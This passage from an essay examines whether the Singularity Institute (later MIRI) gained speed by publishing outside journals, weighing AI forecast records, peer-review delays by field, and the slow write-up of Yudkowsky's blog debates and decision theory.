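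Yudkowsky later discussed his 1999 forecast in an essay written as a dialogue. He quotes his younger self as expecting AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and protests that almost nobody at the time attached probabilities to such forecasts. In the version of the Plan he last changed in April 2001, he himself gave percentages for the arrival of nanotechnology and wrote that people should express beliefs as "curves and probabilities", but he gave only a year for AI.

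Yudkowsky expected AI in 2008, so waiting two years for a journal in 2001 would have taken up a large part of the time he thought was left. In hindsight, he could have waited without missing any deadline, but he could not have known this then. If he made a mistake, it was settling on so early a date with so little outside criticism, since his choice of where to publish followed from that date.

### How reliable AI forecasts had been

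People had been predicting human-level AI for half a century before the Institute existed, and had done so poorly. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI had compiled by searching online. Of these, 95 gave a date. Even excluding dates after 2100, the forecasts had a standard deviation of 26 years, and they did not converge over time. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and the forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern.

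*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that forecasts of 15 to 25 years were the most common. The Institute had this evidence early because Sotala was writing for it at the time. Yudkowsky's forecast date of 2020 was 20 years away in 2000, in the middle of that range. His other date, 2008, was much sooner than most forecasts.

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is hard partly because forecasters improve when they learn quickly whether they were right, and in this case they may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and colleagues also separate work that needs only effort from work that needs new ideas. A project manager can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. MIRI illustrates this with the mathematician David Hilbert, who lectured on three open problems in the early 1920s. He expected everyone in the room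 to live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, some of them to see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none of them to see the third problem solved. Mathematicians solved the third problem within a few years and proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, but they still had not settled the Riemann hypothesis when Muehlhauser told the story in 2013.

Experts can also be too cautious. At the 1989 computer chess championship, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion, which happened in 1997. Thirteen guessed earlier years, one guessed the right year, 28 guessed later years and one said never. People who simply extended the trend in playing strength came very close.

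Forecasts from people who work on AI may also be biased. *AI Timelines*, AI Impacts' collection of research on such forecasts, suggests that the field attracts people who already expect quick success, and that this may make their forecasts decades earlier than they would otherwise be. The same bias may affect forecasts from a non-profit whose founders set it up because they expected AI soon.

In early 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller tried to reach a more representative group by writing to the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, but only 29 replied. According to a review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the median estimates were 2024 for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs, and 2050 for a 50% chance. The respondents disagreed widely. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

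Most researchers at MIRI roughly accepted the median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of advanced AI. These dates support the argument from speed better than the Institute's early forecasts did, because the argument no longer depends on knowing when AI will come. A researcher who expects AI in about 2050, but sees a 10% chance of it within eleven years, has some reason to hurry now. How strongly that counts against publishing in a journal depends on how long the journal takes.

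## How long peer review took

At the end of 2012, journals took about a year on average to publish a submitted paper, and about fourteen months in the humanities and social sciences. These averages count only the time at the journal that accepted the paper, so an author who had already tried two other journals could easily have waited much longer.

### Delays by field

In *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, Björk and Solomon (2013) measured the delay for 2,700 papers. They randomly picked 15 journals from each of nine broad fields and took 20 papers from each journal, working backwards from its last paper of 2012. The Institute's first journal articles also came out in 2012.

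| Field | Months from submission to acceptance | Months from acceptance to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Engineering | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Biomedicine | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Earth science | 5.7 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Social science | 6.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Arts and letters | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
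| All | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

The table has no row for any of the Institute's own subjects. Philosophy is closest to arts and letters, and cognitive science is probably closest to social science, so an author in either field could expect to wait about 14 months. AI research is somewhere between engineering and mathematics, at 9 to 13 months. Risk analysis draws on both engineering and social science.

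The most prestigious journals were slower than these averages in some fields. In *Publishing Economics*, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2021) looked at papers that leading journals published in 2012 and 2013. At two psychology journals and one in political science, the average paper took 12.8 months to be accepted and 18.1 to appear, and a tenth of papers took 22 months or more to be accepted. Acceptance took 5.8 months at *Nature* and *PNAS*, two of the most cited science journals, and 24.7 months at five leading economics journals.

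Delays were already long when the Institute started. Björk and Solomon cite an earlier study of three journals in economics, management and psychology, where the average delay had reached 23.8 months by 2000. At six statistics journals, the average was 22.3 months in 1999. Most of the earlier studies covered well-known journals with demanding reviewers, which may be why the reader who commented on Muehlhauser's April 2011 post put the average delay at close to two years, when a random sample of journals gives about one year.

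The 2012 figures have errors in both directions. Björk and Solomon could use only journals that print submission and acceptance dates, and they suspect that publishers with long delays prefer not to disclose them, which would make the figures too low. More than half of their sample came from two large publishers. Björk and Solomon also usually counted to the date of the journal issue, which overstates the delay for the many journals that by then put accepted papers online earlier.

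### Where the months went

The American Philosophical Association (2024) runs a survey in which philosophers report how long journals took to give a first verdict. In 1,568 reports from the latest five years, the average was 3.2 months. The verdict took less than three months in 55% of cases and more than six in 15%. Nobody can check these reports, but the editors of 38 philosophy journals gave a similar figure in the British Philosophical Association's *Journal Survey*, putting the average time in review at 2.7 months.

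Some journals were much faster than others. *Ergo* took 1.5 months on average to give a first verdict, and *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* took 7. PJIP's *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)* gives 3.0 months for *Mind* and 3.5 for *Synthese*. These figures are recent, and some journals may have been slower in the Institute's early years. The *Journal of Philosophy*, for example, averaged about 5.6 months in the latest five years of reports, but 7.7 months across all the reports on its APA Journal Surveys page, and the survey goes back to 2009.

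Journals usually reject a paper at the first verdict and hardly ever accept it. APA Journal Surveys' *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* page lists 449 first verdicts. The journal accepted one paper outright, rejected 82% and requested a revised version of 18%. It later accepted three-quarters of the revised papers, so nearly every paper it published went through a second round. Rejected authors may learn little from the wait. At *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, only 26% of authors reported receiving any reviewer's comments, after an average wait of two and a half months.

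Revision also takes time, and the author controls much of it. Hadavand and colleagues obtained the full history of 241 papers from three of the top five economics journals. About half went through three rounds, counting the original submission, and 22% went through four or more. Papers of typical speed spent about 10 months with the journal and 10 with their authors. The slowest tenth spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with their authors. Differences in how long authors took accounted for more than half of the variation in time to acceptance.

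Hadavand and colleagues blame authors for putting off revisions. The economist Berk Özler disagrees in Development Impact's *The long slog of publishing in economics*, because reviewers often ask for substantial new work. One of his papers received a ten-page report, and his team's replies brought the document to more than thirty pages. But much of that work is new data analysis, which a conceptual paper about AI would not need. An author at the Institute who was in a hurry could probably have returned a revised paper within weeks and avoided much of the delay that economists complain about.

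In 2012, the stage between acceptance and publication took almost half of the total time, and at a journal with a backlog the wait for an issue alone could last a year or more. Björk and Solomon attribute 71% of the variation in this stage to differences between journals. Before acceptance, 56% of the variation was between papers in the same journal and only 12% between fields, so a field's average is a poor guide to how long any one paper will take to be accepted.

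Some journals were fast. Seven in the sample had been free to read online from the start, and they published papers six months after submission on average, less than two months of which came after acceptance. Seven journals are too few to prove much, but megajournals, which are very large online journals such as *PLoS ONE*, are similarly fast. Their reviewers check whether a paper is sound and leave readers to judge its importance. *Publishing speed and acceptance rates of open access megajournals* reports that they take almost half a year and accept 50 to 55% of submissions. However, they suit experiments better than philosophical arguments, and a paper on Friendly AI would have been an odd fit.

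Delays in edited books are harder to measure because publishers rarely print submission dates for chapters. Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* took about three years to be published, longer than the average at almost any journal.

### Starting again after a rejection

Authors can usually submit to only one journal at a time, so each rejection adds to the wait. Björk and Solomon point out that their figures leave out the time added by rejections.

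An illustrative calculation shows how much rejections can delay publication. Suppose that every journal takes *r* months to review a paper and accepts it with probability *p*, and that the author sends a rejected paper to the next journal on the same day. The author then needs 1/*p* submissions on average, so the expected review time is *r*/*p*. With *r* = 4 and *p* = 0.25, that is four submissions and 16 months. Adding 6 months for revision and production brings the total to 22 months.

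The next table keeps *r* at 4 months and changes only the chance of acceptance.

| Chance of acceptance at each journal | Expected submissions | Expected months of review | Expected total in months | Chance of publication within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 14 | 94% |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 22 | 68% |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 46 | 34% |
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 86 | 19% |

The expected total is longer than most papers would take, because a few would be rejected many times and raise the average. With a 25% chance of acceptance at each journal, a quarter of papers would appear within 10 months and more than half within 18. But one in ten would still not be accepted after eight submissions, which take 32 months.

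Prestigious philosophy journals have some of the lowest acceptance rates in the table. A commenter on Daily Nous' *New Site Collects and Standardizes Philosophy Journal Information* quotes a rate of 4% for *Ethics* and thinks even this is too high for recent years. In Leiter Reports' *Detailed submissions data for journals* (2014), a commenter quotes survey figures of 3.9% for *Philosophical Review* and 21.6% for the *Journal of Philosophy*. The 21.6% figure is probably too high, since authors are more likely to report acceptances than rejections.

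Review times and acceptance rates from real journals also imply long waits. If every journal resembled the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, which took 2.9 months to give a first verdict and accepted 13.6% of submissions, the expected wait for acceptance would be 21 months, before any revision or production. With APA Journal Surveys' figures for the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 4.9 months and 13.2%, it would be 37 months.

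Real authors usually do better than this. The acceptance rates cover all submissions, including papers that no journal should publish, so a good paper is more likely to be accepted than the average one. Authors also tend to try a less selective journal after each rejection, and they can improve the paper between attempts. Editors can often reject an unsuitable paper in days.

But papers on unusual topics may take longer to get accepted, because the same objection can come up at every journal. Suppose that half of all papers have a 40% chance at each journal and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is still 25%, but the first group waits an average of 10 months for an acceptance and the second waits 40, so the average wait across all papers is 25 months, not 16. An author with a strange idea who relies on the average acceptance rate will expect too short a wait. Nobody knows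 what the chance was for a paper on Friendly AI in 2005, but Muehlhauser's complaint that journals disliked novelty implies that it was low. If he was right, bias among reviewers delayed the Institute more than slow reviewing did.

Parallel submission would remove most of this delay. Leading American law reviews allow it, and Björk and Solomon mention reports that these reviews publish much faster than journals in other fields. In the illustration, an author who submits to four journals at once, with a 25% chance at each, has a 68% chance of at least one acceptance after four months. Submitting to them one at a time, the author would need 16 months to reach the same chance.

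### Was "4 months to 2 years" a fair range?

Muehlhauser's range was about right for the delay at a single journal. In arts and letters, the average delay was 14.2 months, with a standard deviation of 7.7 months. If delays followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true, about four in five papers would have taken between four months and two years.

He did not say what period his range covered. It would have been too long for the time to acceptance in most fields outside economics, since the average in arts and letters was only about seven months. If he meant the whole time from the first submission, including rejections, the range would have been too short for many papers.

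"Multi-year" therefore describes an unlucky paper better than a typical one. A sound philosophy paper on a familiar topic probably took between one and two years from its first submission, and an AI paper could take less than one. Waits of more than two years were common at leading economics journals, where the Institute had little reason to submit, and were likely for papers rejected by several journals in a row.

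This supports a weaker form of the premise that journals add a long delay. The usual delay was about a year. The Institute could reasonably have expected a longer one for its strangest papers, but it could have limited the delay by choosing fast journals and revising quickly. It had published no journal articles by 2011, so Muehlhauser could not estimate the delay from the Institute's own publications.

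### Review in 2025 and 2026

Machine learning researchers now publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, had its submission deadline in mid-May 2025 and announced decisions about four months later, in mid-September. That matches the lower end of Muehlhauser's range, but authors also have to wait for the deadline. If a conference has one deadline a year and authors finish their papers at random times, they wait six months on average before review starts.

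The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) publishes the papers of a conference on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. On 29 October 2026 it announced that it would drop its single deadline, take papers all year and publish every quarter. Its editors mostly wanted better reviews. They said that when hundreds of submissions arrive together, they go to reviewers who are available rather than those who know the subject, and papers that need more discussion cannot get it. Authors will no longer have to wait for the deadline to submit, but they will lose the guarantee of a decision by a certain date.

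Journals that check mathematical proofs can still be slow. TheoretiCS, a theoretical computer science journal, reviews papers in two phases. Its *Statistics of the Journal as of May 2025* (2025) shows that of the 62 papers submitted in 2024, the journal had accepted 16 by May 2025 and 21 were still in the second phase. It expects to accept those 21 eventually, so more than half of the 2024 submissions it was likely to accept had already waited at least four months, and some had probably waited more than a year.

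MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper to a new journal for alignment research, the field that grew out of work on Friendly AI. The editors had previously accepted submissions by invitation only. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the managing editors, first described the project in *An alignment journal coming soon*. In the comments, one of the organisers said their "ambitious goal" was about one month from submission to publication, but did not expect to reach it at the start.

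The Alignment Journal hopes to speed up peer review by paying reviewers. One proposed scale offers $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline that the review arrives. A reviewer who takes three weeks over a 20-page paper would earn $600. The organisers had already offered reviewers money, without a bonus for speed, in an experiment with the proceedings of a 2025 conference. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to reply to authors' responses. The journal therefore hopes its bonuses will speed up these later exchanges too.

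The Singularity Institute could not have published everything in the Alignment Journal. The journal turns away essays that set out a position or a research agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and it is unlikely to review work on AI governance. It does welcome decision theory, and one commenter on the first announcement said he would submit Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory. The organisers have promised to publish the journal's turnaround times.

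## How fast blogs and technical reports were

An author could publish an argument on a blog the day he finished writing it, and readers often answered within a day. A complete, organised account of the same argument could still take years, even without peer review. The Singularity Institute had more ideas than people to write them up, and the shortage of writers probably delayed some of its best-known work for longer than a typical journal would have.

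### Fifty-five posts in seven weeks

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on Overcoming Bias shows how quickly bloggers could exchange arguments. They disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would soon outstrip the rest of the world. MIRI later collected the posts, with their original dates, in an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

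On 12 November 2008, Hanson posted about an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. The next day he reported "lots of thoughtful answers" and turned to a real case, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's team had set out to build tools for building better tools and had shown the public its first computer mouse in 1968, but it never came close to that kind of dominance. Hanson published two more posts on 15 and 16 November.

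The debate proper has 55 posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote all but three, in roughly equal numbers, and guests Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote the rest. Timelines dates the debate to November and December 2008, so together the writers averaged more than one post a day for at most seven weeks.

They also corrected each other quickly. In his fourth post, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, and described a competitor that dominates all the others as "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he himself used the word to describe an AI's goals, and that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and proposed several more, many of which Hanson added to the post. A reviewer who knew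 the Institute's work would probably have caught the misunderstanding before publication, but the two men cleared it up in a few comments.

At about that time, academics were debating the same subject in print much more slowly. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers published a paper on the intelligence explosion, the idea that AIs might design ever more capable AIs. Other academics responded, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012, so one round of argument took about two years.

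Muehlhauser's favourite example of fast research was the Polymath Project, a group effort to solve a problem on a mathematician's blog. In his video answers of December 2011, he read out an account of it by the physicist Michael Nielsen. Nobody commented for the first seven hours. Over the next 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, and the organiser then announced that they had probably solved a harder problem than the one he had set. But the group still had months of "cleanup work" to do. A blog speeds up the exchange of ideas much more than it speeds up the writing of the finished paper.

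### From the debate to a report

Anyone who wanted to understand Yudkowsky's side of the debate in 2009 had to read about two dozen of his posts in order, along with the posts he was answering. The exchange fills more than 400 pages in the e-book. Readers of LessWrong saw the problem and tried to turn the posts into a journal article. Their draft, on the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* page, lists twelve of Yudkowsky's posts as material, nearly all from the debate, and links to the submission guidelines of *Minds and Machines*. They wrote an abstract and a few paragraphs on the importance and limits of human intelligence, but only a few lines of notes for the section on how fast an AI could improve itself, which was the subject of the debate.

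Yudkowsky wrote the organised version himself, and MIRI released it as a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), about four and a half years after the debate. In it, he reduced much of the disagreement to the question of how much further improvement each gain makes possible if an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself.

He explained the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in the pile. It grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if *k* is below 1. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived by-products. Without these late neutrons, *k* would have been only 0.9946. If the neutrons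 released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The report applies the same three cases to AI. If *k* is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, much as earlier technologies did. If *k* is well above 1 and an AI can reinvest its gains at once, it soon far surpasses people. Yudkowsky attributed the middle view roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this was fair to his position.

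The report was not peer reviewed, so peer review cannot explain the four and a half years. Yudkowsky was mostly working on other things. He finished his long series of rationality posts in April 2009, began publishing a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction in February 2010, and was writing a book on rationality in 2011. In December 2011, Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky spent "some of his time" on AI and planned to return to it full-time once a separate organisation had taken over the rationality work. These projects brought the Institute recruits and donors. Still, Yudkowsky left his main argument about the speed of AI progress in scattered posts for years, even though he thought the world had little time left for AI safety research.

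The format also slowed him down. In *New report*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he had first planned another series of posts, but as he worked, the parts became too interdependent to split up easily. The paper was 40,000 words long, and he hoped it would be more coherent than the debate.

### What readers did to the report

The comments under the announcement were a kind of open review, and Yudkowsky's responses to them can be seen in the version of the report that MIRI last modified on 13 September 2013. Several readers disliked the introduction, which opened by explaining how the statistician I. J. Good got his English name. One of them begged Yudkowsky to move the explanation anywhere else, even to a footnote, and in the September version it is a footnote. Another thought he should write "agent" instead of "agency", and that version has a footnote defending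 his choice.

One reader pointed out a mathematical mistake. Yudkowsky had illustrated the first case, in which progress fizzles out, with an AI that gets a return equal to the logarithm of the work it invests. He added up the logarithm, the logarithm of the logarithm and so on, as the AI reinvested each return. But starting from 1,000 units of work, the natural logarithms run 6.91, 1.93, 0.66 and −0.42, and the next is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. The September version instead adds each return to the original 1,000 units before taking the next logarithm. The returns are then 6.908 and 6.915 and hardly change after that, which is the levelling-off Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate.

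Yudkowsky did not follow all the advice. The same reader wanted more on computational complexity, the study of how much computing power different problems require, and thought the blog-like style might put off newcomers expecting a typical research paper. Another reader wanted the abstract cut to a single paragraph, but it still runs onto a second page. A journal editor could have insisted on such changes.

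Another commenter thought that a competent technical writer could turn the report into a paper ready to submit in "a couple of days, maybe a week", though much of it would have to be cut. That sounds optimistic for a 40,000-word document, but even two months would have been a small fraction of the time since the debate. The commenter did not know whether MIRI wanted to submit the report.

### Timeless decision theory

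Yudkowsky took even longer to write up his theory of rational choice, timeless decision theory, and readers had to press him for the first outline. He designed it for cases such as Newcomb's problem, in which a being that predicts people's choices very reliably offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the being predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The contents are already fixed when you choose, so a follower of causal decision theory, a leading theory in philosophy, takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

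Yudkowsky argued that you should choose as if you controlled the result of your mind's calculation everywhere that calculation is run. The being has in effect run it to predict you, so you should take one box and get the million. He compared this to two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. If you see 56,088 on the first, you know what the second shows, although neither affects the other.

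In the summer of 2009 he wrote on LessWrong that he had worked out such a theory, but explaining it would take a long series of posts and was not his top writing priority unless somebody let him do a PhD on it. He then asked readers for help with related problems he could not solve. One reader compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity.

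Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, published his own theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* because, he explained, there seemed to be "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing his any time soon. Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's post to 13 August 2009. Dai then asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that his theory was mainly about uncertainty over the results of calculations, since this would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short list of starting ideas from which a well-read person could rebuild the theory. Another LessWrong post had linked to it by 25 August, so he must have published it within twelve days of Dai's post.

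He could write an outline quickly once he decided to. The theory was older, since he said he had used it as "hidden background" in earlier posts about free will. He still thought a proper account would take "a mini-book", and he was not sure writing one was the best use of his time. Until August 2009, other people could not use the theory because he had other priorities, not because he was waiting for a journal.

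Criticism came quickly after the outline appeared. In the comments, one reader described a contest in which you enter a program to play the prisoner's dilemma against programs that follow Yudkowsky's theory. Two players who cooperate get 5 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. Each rival program has an even chance of meeting your program or another of its own kind. The rivals all reason alike, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. If your program follows causal decision theory, it always defects. The rivals then expect 2.5 points from cooperating (the average of 5 and 0) and 1 point from defecting, so they cooperate. Your program gets 6 points when it meets one of them, whereas a program that followed Yudkowsky's theory would get 5.

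The contest was a problem for Yudkowsky because he had claimed that people who followed his theory would have no reason to replace it with another. He replied that his claim did not cover problems of that kind, but agreed it was "an interesting dilemma". The philosopher Gary Drescher posted a separate objection on 4 February 2010, less than six months after the outline. At the average speed of a philosophy journal, an article submitted in August 2009 would not have come out until autumn 2010.

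Yudkowsky's full account, *Timeless Decision Theory*, followed in 2010 as a Singularity Institute report of more than a hundred pages. One reader complained that it lacked the formal presentation of the decision procedure that Yudkowsky had promised, and that it ended with a note that it had been "cut off here". The Institute could release an unfinished text because it did not have to satisfy an editor. But philosophers still had no version of ordinary length to read.

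MIRI continued this work with a successor theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in the preprint *Functional Decision Theory*. They first posted it in October 2017, more than eight years after the LessWrong outline, and revised it in May 2018. They spent some of those years improving the theory, so the gap overstates how long the write-up took.

### Thirty to forty unwritten papers

The debate and the decision theory were at least public in some form. In December 2011, Muehlhauser mentioned 30 to 40 unwritten papers for which he considered the conceptual work done, but outsiders could not find some of the ideas.

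The Institute's publication list has 18 items from 2009 to 2011, an average of six a year. At that rate, its backlog of 35 papers would have taken almost six years to write, even if nobody had a new idea in the meantime. A paper in the middle of the queue would have waited about three years for someone to start on it, far longer than the usual wait at a journal.

If each journal took a year to publish a paper, the last of the 35 would come out after about seven years instead of six, because reviewers can read one paper while its author writes the next. The extra work would cause a longer delay. If a journal version took half as much work again as a working paper, output would fall from six papers a year to four, and the Institute would need almost nine years to finish, nearly three years more. The one-half is only a guess, since Muehlhauser never gave a figure. Still, for an organisation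 short of writers, his complaint about hours was much stronger than his complaint about calendar delay.

The Institute had also just lost a writer, because Muehlhauser had moved from researcher to executive director. He said that its research team "took a hit" from the move. He wanted to publish detailed explanations of the main open problems in Friendly AI, but was short of researchers and money.

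Muehlhauser's figure of 30 to 40 is probably too high, or at least the papers were less complete than he suggested. He gave it while appealing for people to work for him, so he had a reason to make the work sound ready. Authors often discover gaps in an argument only when they write it down, and Muehlhauser seems to have known this. In the comments under *funding good research*, a later LessWrong post about paying academics to write papers, he remarked that anyone who makes an argument clear enough to attack properly has done "at least half our work for us". If so, the conceptual work on an unwritten paper was at best half finished.

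According to the same post, the Institute had given the philosopher Rachael Briggs a $20,000 grant to write an introductory paper on timeless decision theory. A commenter, apparently also Muehlhauser, explained that this paper was particularly difficult because Briggs would need many months to decide what to emphasise and to fit about 200 pages of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal would print. At the same price, filling the gap with 35 papers would have cost $700,000, though most would have been easier to write.

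Readers disagreed about whether the grant was good value. One worked for a consultancy that would have charged the same amount for about twelve days of his time. Another pointed out that the American Educational Research Association offered no more than $20,000 for a year-long project, and asked researchers only to submit an article, not to get it published. A third thought Briggs's reputation would attract more attention from philosophers than dozens of papers by other people, which would mean the Institute was paying for readers and credibility as well as writing.

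A lack of writers remained the main obstacle for at least a year or so. *Desired articles on AI risk?*, a list from before April 2013, includes 17 forthcoming articles and books on the risks of advanced AI and another 26 that the compiler wished somebody was writing. Some of the 17 were also unfinished, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AI risk.

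### How long formal publication took

The next table lists the first public version and the formal publication of some of this work. A dash means the work never came out in a journal or in a book from an academic publisher.

| Work | First public version | Later informal version | Formal publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Creating Friendly AI" | April 2001 | June 2001 | – | – |
| "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" | April 2002 | – | 2007, book chapter | About 5 years |
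| "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" | May 2004 | – | – | – |
| Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Written in 2005 | – | 2008, book chapters | About 3 years from writing |
| Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson | November 2008 | 2013 report | – | – |
| Timeless decision theory | August 2009 | 2010 report | – | – |
| "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" | 2012 | – | 2012, journal article | Less than a year |
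| "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model" | 2012 | – | April 2013, book chapter | Up to 15 months |

Yudkowsky took the technical report "Creating Friendly AI" from version 0.9 to version 1.0 in 58 days when he gave it his full attention. The debate, by contrast, took more than four years to become a report. Technical reports saved the Institute the time that journals spend on review, but the Institute still had to wait for an author to write them.

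Like "Levels of Organization", the last two works in the table were available before their formal publication. Both are by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Institute, and both were online in 2012. MIRI's authors also cited papers before they were in print. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky recommended a survey by Muehlhauser and Salamon as a 2012 paper, although the book containing it only came out in April 2013.

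The long gaps in the table are all for edited books. When Muehlhauser complained about journals, the Institute had experienced academic delays only with books and conferences. A 2012 LessWrong post, *Three new papers on AI risk*, lists eight peer-reviewed works that the Institute's researchers and associates expected to publish that year, compared with five in all previous years combined. According to an update to the post, the "endless delays of the academic publishing world" pushed many of the eight into 2013.

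Four of the eight came out in 2012 as planned, all of them journal articles. These were the safety engineering paper in *Topoi* and that year's three articles by Shulman, Bostrom and Sotala. The four delayed works were all book chapters. Three were in *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the fourth was Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. *ai risk bibliography draft* still lists that fourth chapter as forthcoming, and a reader asked there why the compiler had not simply linked to the chapter's draft.

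Eight works are a small sample, and the four articles may have been closer to completion when the list was drawn up. But books are late more often because one late chapter can delay the whole book, while a journal can leave out a late article and print the rest. The publisher could not print *Singularity Hypotheses* until all 20 chapters were ready. If each chapter had a 90% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would be on time was 12%.

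Reviewers may have caused part of the books' delay, but the dates don't show how much. There is no sign that reviewers delayed the four works in the table that have no formal publication. The Institute issued them itself and seems never to have submitted them. Briggs's grant and the reader's offhand estimate of a week's editing suggest that the Institute could have prepared shorter versions if it had found the money or the writers. Yudkowsky may have sent one of the four to a journal and never mentioned the rejection, but his published comments contain no hint of it.

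The choice of works affects the comparison. The table would not list a paper as a formal publication if several journals rejected it and its authors then gave up, so the formal gaps are probably too short. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the gap starts with the first public version and leaves out the time an idea spent in somebody's head, which was at least several months for timeless decision theory. The table also omits Muehlhauser's 30 to 40 unwritten papers. Including them would make the informal route look much slower, because many of their ideas had no public version from which to start counting.

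Seven of the nine works in the table also either date from before 2009 and are by Yudkowsky alone, or began as his blog posts in 2008 and 2009. He admitted that he was slow at long pieces of writing, so the Institute's other researchers may have taken less time than he did to turn an idea into a report. Shulman, Sotala and their colleagues wrote most of the Institute's papers after 2008, and they sent more of them to conferences and journals.

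## Whether preprints made the choice unnecessary

An author can post a finished paper online and submit it to a journal on the same day, so readers don't have to wait for the journal. This is the most serious objection to the argument from speed, because it applies even if the problem was urgent and journals were slow. Muehlhauser made the objection himself in June 2012, six months after giving delay as a reason to keep most of the Institute's work out of journals.

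### The debate of June 2012

He was replying to Alyssa Vance, who had posted eleven reasons on LessWrong why academic papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. Her first was that the time lag "is huge", months or even years. She compared publishing ideas to releasing software, because a team that releases often learns of its mistakes sooner and can start on the next version. Blog posts had this advantage, and long documents could also be published quickly. When Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell posted a long critique of the Institute, Yudkowsky answered with a long document of his own in about three weeks.

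Vance accepted that papers bring prestige and satisfy grant agencies, and objected only to using them for discussion.

Muehlhauser agreed that papers were a poor place for discussion but did not think it mattered. In his reply, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, he wrote that almost all such discussion already took place elsewhere. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could because they shared so much background that nobody had written up. He wrote that "nobody is waiting around for papers to come out", since most of the Institute's papers drew on mailing lists and LessWrong posts, and the Institute put most of its peer-reviewed work online as preprints as soon as the authors had written it.

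But a preprint saves only the months between finishing a paper and publishing it. Vance had pointed out that most papers also take months to write, and people outside that three-hour conversation still had to wait for somebody to write up the background.

Vance replied, apparently within half an hour. She argued that if papers were a good place for discussion, the staff would talk less and write more papers. She also asked why the Institute should spend time and money putting papers into journal form if most readers found them on its website. Muehlhauser could not answer this second question by pointing to preprints, because it was about labour rather than delay.

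He answered by listing what the papers were for. Three purposes were close to his reasons from March 2011: reaching able, busy people who filter by peer review, saving the staff from repeating explanations, and gaining credibility. He added that papers showed the Institute could do serious research, and that writing them forced authors to be clear and to connect their claims to existing evidence. He complained that readers of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references to check. He later noticed that he had not thought to list original research, though he said papers sometimes produced it.

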